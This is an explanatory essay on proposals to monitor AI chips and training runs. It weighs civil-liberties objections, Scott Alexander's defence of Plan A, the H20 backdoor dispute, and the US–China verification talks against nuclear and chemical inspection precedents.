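Civil-liberties critics worry that a system built to find a few enormous training runs would gradually cover ordinary computing. They argue that uranium enrichment is clearly an industrial activity, while an AI chip is an optimised version of hardware that billions of people own. If the law covered only certain chips, manufacturers would design products just outside the definition, and officials would have to examine designs in ever greater detail. A government with the power to monitor and license chips could also use it against political opponents.

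As AI training requires less compute, the rules become more likely to spread, because a threshold lowered to match would eventually cover smaller machines.

Designers try to make monitoring acceptable mainly by limiting what the devices cover and record. Most proposals cover only data-centre chips, and many designs measure quantities such as power, operations or traffic volume, which do not reveal what a user wrote. Network taps that support reruns are an important exception.

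In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (July 2026), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defends AI chip regulation against critics of Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for a US–China agreement on AI. The plan would require chip factories, large buyers and data centres to register with the government and accept inspections. Data centres would publish basic facts about their training runs, including their size. The chips would eventually contain software that let either country stop them from working.

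Alexander points out that an H100 costs about $40,000, so no ordinary phone or laptop contains one. Plan A estimates that training a frontier model on consumer devices would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, which nobody could assemble secretly. If efficiency triples each year, then after two years matching today's frontier model would take about 0.6–1.1%, which is still tens of millions of devices. The critics are right that the number of devices needed is falling, but for now it is far too high for secret training.

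The exemption for consumer hardware is not permanent, however. Under Plan A, the government would consider limiting production through tradable permits, or redesigning the chips so that they could not train AI, if production were on course to reach about twice today's level. Alexander expects this around the mid-2030s at current growth rates. The government would then be influencing the price or design of laptops, though people would not need a licence for one.

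### How far does the comparison with medicines go?

Alexander compares chip regulation to the American rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. The factories that make them and the pharmacies that buy them must register, accept inspections and guard against theft. Yet Xanax costs only about $14 a month, and most people who don't make or handle these medicines hardly notice the rules. He argues that chips should be easier to regulate because fewer, larger companies make them.

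He admits that the medicine rules cause paperwork, missed prescriptions and sometimes severe shortages. He expects Plan A to make the AI chip industry one of the most heavily regulated in the United States, moving it from about the 50th percentile to the 95th, though he initially estimated only the 75th. He guesses that chip prices would rise by a few per cent, while the price of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year.

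The comparison is good evidence that a government can regulate a whole supply chain without creating a police state. But the medicine rules also include surveillance of individuals. When a pharmacy dispenses a controlled medicine, it records the sale in a database that every doctor in the state can consult. The equivalent for chips would be a record of who rents computing power and for what.

Unlike medicine factories, AI data centres also process private conversations, so the choice of device matters most for privacy. Plan A calls for consumer AI services to keep no data, but taps with reruns depend on stored messages. Consumer services would therefore need almost immediate checks or a different kind of device.

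Alexander responds that people already live with more intrusive monitoring. Banks check their customers' transactions, and about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to alert the police about a user who later killed eight people in Canada. He also notes that in January 2026 the Trump administration introduced identity checks on chip buyers and security requirements for their customers, with little public protest. These examples show that chip monitoring would not be unusually intrusive, but the lack of protest doesn't show that the public accepted the new rules, because many people may not have heard of them.

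The risk of political control is harder to dismiss, because some lawmakers already want to go beyond monitoring. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) says the Chip Security Act would only locate chips, not disable them. But Congressman Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill next year that would require a licence to operate advanced processors, which each chip would have to verify before going online. So far this is only his plan, but it is the kind of expansion critics predict.

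Alexander concedes that a government might adopt the parts of Plan A that concentrate power and leave out those meant to spread it. For instance, it could adopt the plan's ban on new open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) after 2030, but not its requirement that companies publish their research so that others could build comparable models.

Monitoring hardware that cannot stop a chip offers better protection than a promise not to stop it. A passive splitter on a cable can't interrupt the traffic, and a byte counter can't read messages that the operator has encrypted. But an update could give new abilities to software on a server or to a programmable network processor. A law that limited the purpose of monitoring would therefore be more credible if it also required devices with these physical limits and let outside experts inspect them.

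Polls on data centres are weak evidence of whether the public would accept such devices. IFP cites a recent Gallup poll in which a large majority of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, but the question was not about monitoring the chips inside. Someone who opposes a local data centre might support monitoring its chips, or might distrust the government doing the monitoring. Politicians are already responding to the opposition to construction, and IFP counted fourteen states considering proposals for a moratorium on data centres.

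## Would rival states accept monitoring of their data centres?

Monitoring between the United States and China would need the consent of both governments, because neither can overrule the other as it can its own companies. Each would have to let the other learn something about its most important computers. The two governments have been holding talks on AI since September 2026, but the published agenda covers risks, testing and incident alerts, not monitoring hardware.

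### What each side would gain and expose

Under the least demanding agreement, both countries would declare in advance any training run above a set size. An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence and strategy, examined such an agreement in August 2026. Failing to declare such a run would be a breach, but both countries could go on building larger models. Laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters would keep tamper-evident records. A jointly run secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong.

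Monitoring would protect each side against surprise. A government that cannot see its rival's training runs may assume the worst and rush into an expensive emergency programme of its own.

However, the same records can expose how quickly a country can bring chips together, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. They can also show how a leading laboratory organises its training.

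An honest register of China's chips would also reveal the smuggled ones and could help American prosecutors trace the sellers. Beijing would probably want a promise that declaring a chip would not lead to charges or new sanctions.

The United States would have to open more chips to inspection than China would. Epoch AI attributes only 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to China. If American companies hold even half the total, inspectors looking for a training run of a given size would have to check about nine times as many chips in the United States as in China.

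An agreement could offer states something in return for accepting monitoring. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that the international agencies for nuclear energy and chemical weapons help their members use those technologies peacefully, and suggests sharing safe AI applications in the same way. The obvious reward for China would be better chips, but China may now value them less. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip it can buy under licence, while it builds up its own industry.

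### Why the leader may not want an exchange of warnings

Suppose an American company starts a 100-day run, and China would need 180 days to respond with one of its own. If China learns of the run only when the American model is finished, it catches up 180 days later. If it learns on the first day, it catches up 80 days after the model is finished, so early notice cuts the American lead by 100 days. In return, the United States gets notice of Chinese runs, which is less useful to it as long as those runs are behind.

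Whether the leading state should object to monitoring depends on how valuable its lead is. According to War on the Rocks, warnings are likely to appeal to both sides if neither thinks a short lead will become permanent, and if emergency catch-up programmes would cost more than secrecy is worth. If a large enough lead brings a lasting and decisive advantage, the leader has no reason to give warnings, though the follower may welcome them.

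American officials currently talk as if the United States leads in AI and wants to stay ahead. Bessent called the US lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models and said China was probably "many years behind" in chips. At the November summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" the technology (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). That remark does not rule out a narrow exchange with China, because he was speaking about global regulation and his government had already accepted a channel for incident warnings.

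The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that efforts to keep AI under control need time most of all, and that cooperation between the two countries could provide it. If the leading country fears its own AI systems, it has a reason to slow down, and it can do so more safely if it can see that the other country is slowing down too.

The state that is behind might not want monitoring either. If the Chinese government hoped to catch up by surprise, with more efficient methods or hidden chips, it would lose that chance by declaring its training runs.

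### The H20 dispute

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American export limits. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking features in exported chips, and claims by American specialists that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. It published no evidence of a backdoor, and Nvidia denied that one existed.

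The regulator may also have wanted to help Chinese chip makers, which would benefit from doubts about the H20's safety. Washington had agreed to let Nvidia resume sales of the chip only about two weeks earlier. In August, Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, claimed that a backdoor could allow remote shutdown and said that buyers were free to choose other chips.

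Even so, the dispute shows how easily a monitoring feature could become a reason to reject a chip. The tracking requirement was only a bill in Congress, and nobody had shown that the H20 contained such a feature. Nvidia also had no good way to prove its denial, because a company cannot show that a secret design has no hidden functions. An American meter or guarantee processor built into exported chips would face the same suspicion with more justification, because it would report on its user.

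The US government would be no more trusting of Chinese equipment. In 2022 its telecommunications regulator stopped authorising new products from Huawei and ZTE on national-security grounds, so American companies seem unlikely to let a Chinese-designed device handle their training traffic.

Monitoring between rival states favours devices outside the chip. A passive splitter on a fibre works the same way whether the chips come from Nvidia or Huawei, and specialists from both countries can take a simple device apart. With the Secure Gateway Device, each side also supplies some of the parts and checks the other's. As China makes more of its own chips, an American verifier that relied on built-in features would have to trust reports signed by Chinese hardware.

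### Three inspections or seven

Amodo argues that verification technology would let the United States and China control the pace of AI development without naive trust, just as it helped rival states cooperate on nuclear weapons. War on the Rocks draws a less encouraging lesson from the same history.

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. The two sides had other disagreements, but they never settled this one, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive checks.

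Suppose seismometers recorded 100 unexplained tremors in a year and ten were secret tests. Three visits to randomly chosen sites would have a 27% chance of finding at least one test, and seven visits would have a 53% chance. Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but neither three nor seven visits could guarantee finding a test. Each government had to judge how much doubt and how many foreign inspectors it could accept.

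Chip inspections would involve a similar choice, but the number of visits would mainly affect how soon a run was detected. In Shavit's design, inspectors need to examine about 730 chips a year for a 90% chance of finding a run of almost 10^25 FLOP among 100,000 H100s. They could check about 245 chips on each of three visits or 105 on each of seven, with nearly the same chance of detection, because the chips keep their records between visits. However, a 100-day run could begin and end between two of three evenly spaced visits, whereas seven visits would be about 52 days apart.

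### Better monitoring can reveal more

Technology could reduce the need for visits, but War on the Rocks argues that software that finds a forbidden run in a stream of records can also find other information in it. A series of signed totals might show how often a laboratory runs large experiments, and gaps in chip availability might show how reliable a country's computers are. Even sparse data could reveal when the next model is due if combined with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers. The other side can also store the data and analyse them years later with better AI.

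An improvement in one part of the system can therefore make another part worse. If a government responds to the improvement by releasing less data, more doubt remains, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks.

The article proposes "filterability" as a remedy. The device should separate the answer the verifier needs from everything else, and the inspected side should be able to check what the device collected, kept and passed on. A byte counter on a capped link comes close to this. A rerun needs the weights and data themselves, so it comes close only if the output is strictly controlled. War on the Rocks calls it conjecture whether any such filter would hold up against a state.

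Reporting less often would also leak less information. But a signed total sent once a quarter would give little warning, since the training run may already be over when it arrives.

### Nuclear safeguards

Under international safeguards, a state declares its nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors measure it and check whether any is missing. Seals and cameras monitor it between visits. A chip register with inspections would work in much the same way. The comparison holds well for the chips themselves, because they can be counted and come from a small number of factories.

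The comparison with nuclear inspection holds less well for checking how chips have been used. Uranium enrichment leaves traces that inspectors can pick up with a cloth long afterwards, but a chip that trained a forbidden model looks the same as one that ran a chatbot, unless something recorded the work at the time.

The amount that matters is also much more stable for nuclear material than for computation. The IAEA uses eight kilograms of plutonium as the approximate quantity from which a state could make a bomb. The computation needed for a given AI capability may be falling threefold a year. At that rate, the plutonium figure would be below one kilogram after two years.

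Monitors of AI training may also have less time to detect a breach than nuclear inspectors do. The IAEA aims to detect a diversion of plutonium or highly enriched uranium that needs little further processing within about a month. If each of the 1.12 million chips that Epoch AI attributes to China performed like an H100 at 40% utilisation, they could carry out 10^26 FLOP in under three days. No state could easily put all its chips on one job, but a tenth of them would need only 26 days. A spot check of archived hashes six months later could prove a breach, but the model would have been in use for months.

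IAEA safeguards mainly bind states that have given up nuclear weapons. The United States and China kept theirs, and each decides which civilian sites to offer for inspection. Data-centre inspectors could therefore borrow the IAEA's methods, but its safeguards are no precedent for either country accepting limits on its own most powerful technology.

Iran's case shows that a monitored state can withhold the evidence inspectors need, and network taps would have the same weakness. In 2021 Iran began withholding the recordings from some IAEA cameras, saying it would hand them over if the United States lifted sanctions, and in 2022 it removed 27 cameras. In most tap designs, the verifier holds only hashes, while the operator keeps the data needed to interpret them. If the operator refused to produce the data, the verifier would know that something was wrong but not what the operator had trained.

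### START and chemical inspections

New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, is a closer precedent for monitoring between two rivals. It allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the host told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors picked one missile to check. The host could cover the warheads as long as the inspectors could still count them.

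The covers on the warheads hid their design but let inspectors count them, which was all the inspectors needed to do. A hash also hides data, but a verifier cannot learn the size or purpose of a training run from it without checking the underlying data.

Missiles also have only one use. War on the Rocks cites work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compare missile silos with biotechnology. Silos are large, fixed and distinctive. A fermenter may make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may hold many trade secrets. That difference helps explain why the Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing body of inspectors. An AI data centre falls in between because it is as easy to spot as a silo, but its purpose is as hard to determine as a fermenter's.

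Inspectors can lose access that a treaty grants them, as happened under New START. Inspections stopped in March 2020, during the pandemic, and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. China was never a party to it and has not accepted foreign inspections of its nuclear forces.

Both countries accept routine inspections of chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the convention is a useful precedent for visits to commercial sites. But US law lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, and the Senate required that no samples leave the country for analysis. Rerunning recorded work on a cluster inside the data centre would meet the Senate's condition. A right of refusal like the president's would be much more damaging, because either government could use it to block inspection of a site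 where a secret run was under way.

### What Plan A would ask of the chips

Plan A, the proposed US–China agreement that Alexander defends, combines registration and inspections with eventual off-switches in the chips. Data centres would also publish the sizes of their training runs, but these figures would be of little use unless the other country could check them using meters, taps and snapshots.

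Chinese commentators accused Nvidia of hiding a remote shutdown function in the H20. Under Plan A, this function would be declared and would apply to both sides, but a country that relied more on AI for its economy and armed forces would lose more from a shutdown. In a crisis, each side might also be tempted to shut down the other's chips before losing the use of its own. A government could protect itself by keeping some unregistered chips in reserve, which would undermine the register.

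Two governments could adopt the register and inspections without the off-switches, since neither depends on them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would limit the FLOP used in training and verify those limits partly by tracking AI chips. Because it would stop the most dangerous development outright, a state would give up far more by joining it than by exchanging warnings.

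### What the two governments are discussing

Official talks are still far from any of this. They grew out of a summit between Trump and Xi in Beijing in May 2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that Beijing announced the AI dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while Washington issued no matching statement. The first session took place in September as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

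At the end of Xi's visit to Washington that month, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence".

Bessent, describing the American agenda on 10 November, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On the Chinese side, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, the account that had attacked the H20, listed three topics: a shared grading of risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a wider framework in which more countries have a say (Wallstreetcn, *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*).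 Neither list includes hardware verification.

The incident channel relies on each country to report its own failures, and much of it is still undefined. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI, but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened its controls on Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. For now, the two governments treat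 chips mainly as something to withhold from each other, which is a poor basis for an agreement to monitor them together.

The next session of the dialogue was set for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unclear whether that session took place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

Researchers outside government have gone further. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, has twelve authors from China, the United States and elsewhere. It draws on past US-Chinese cooperation and discusses how to turn a broad goal into a concrete claim that someone can check. For example, "no secret frontier training" might become "no undeclared run above 10^26 FLOP on these chips".

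They discuss three complementary approaches to verification: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Of the methods described earlier, embedded evaluators seem to fit the first, FlashProve the second, and taps and capped links the third. Combining them makes sense for rivals because a government that refuses foreign inspectors might accept a mathematical proof, and auditors might still be able to check a claim that nobody can yet prove.

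Shih and colleagues describe mechanisms that they say vary in maturity, rather than a system that is ready to install. They say that finding arrangements acceptable to both sides will take more research and testing, as well as work with public authorities and industry. They also consider how the two countries could do the research in a way both would trust. Such research may be the easiest place to begin, because engineers can try to break a tap or a limiter on a small test rack that holds no secret models. If specialists from both countries designed and attacked the same device, there would be less basis for the suspicions behind the H20 dispute.

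The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American foreign-policy institute, recommends an even more cautious start. The two governments would share selected information about emerging threats and ways to detect dangerous abilities in models, while experts would discuss less sensitive subjects in unofficial meetings. This is close to what Bessent described and would not expose any data centres, but each government would have to trust what the other said about its training runs.
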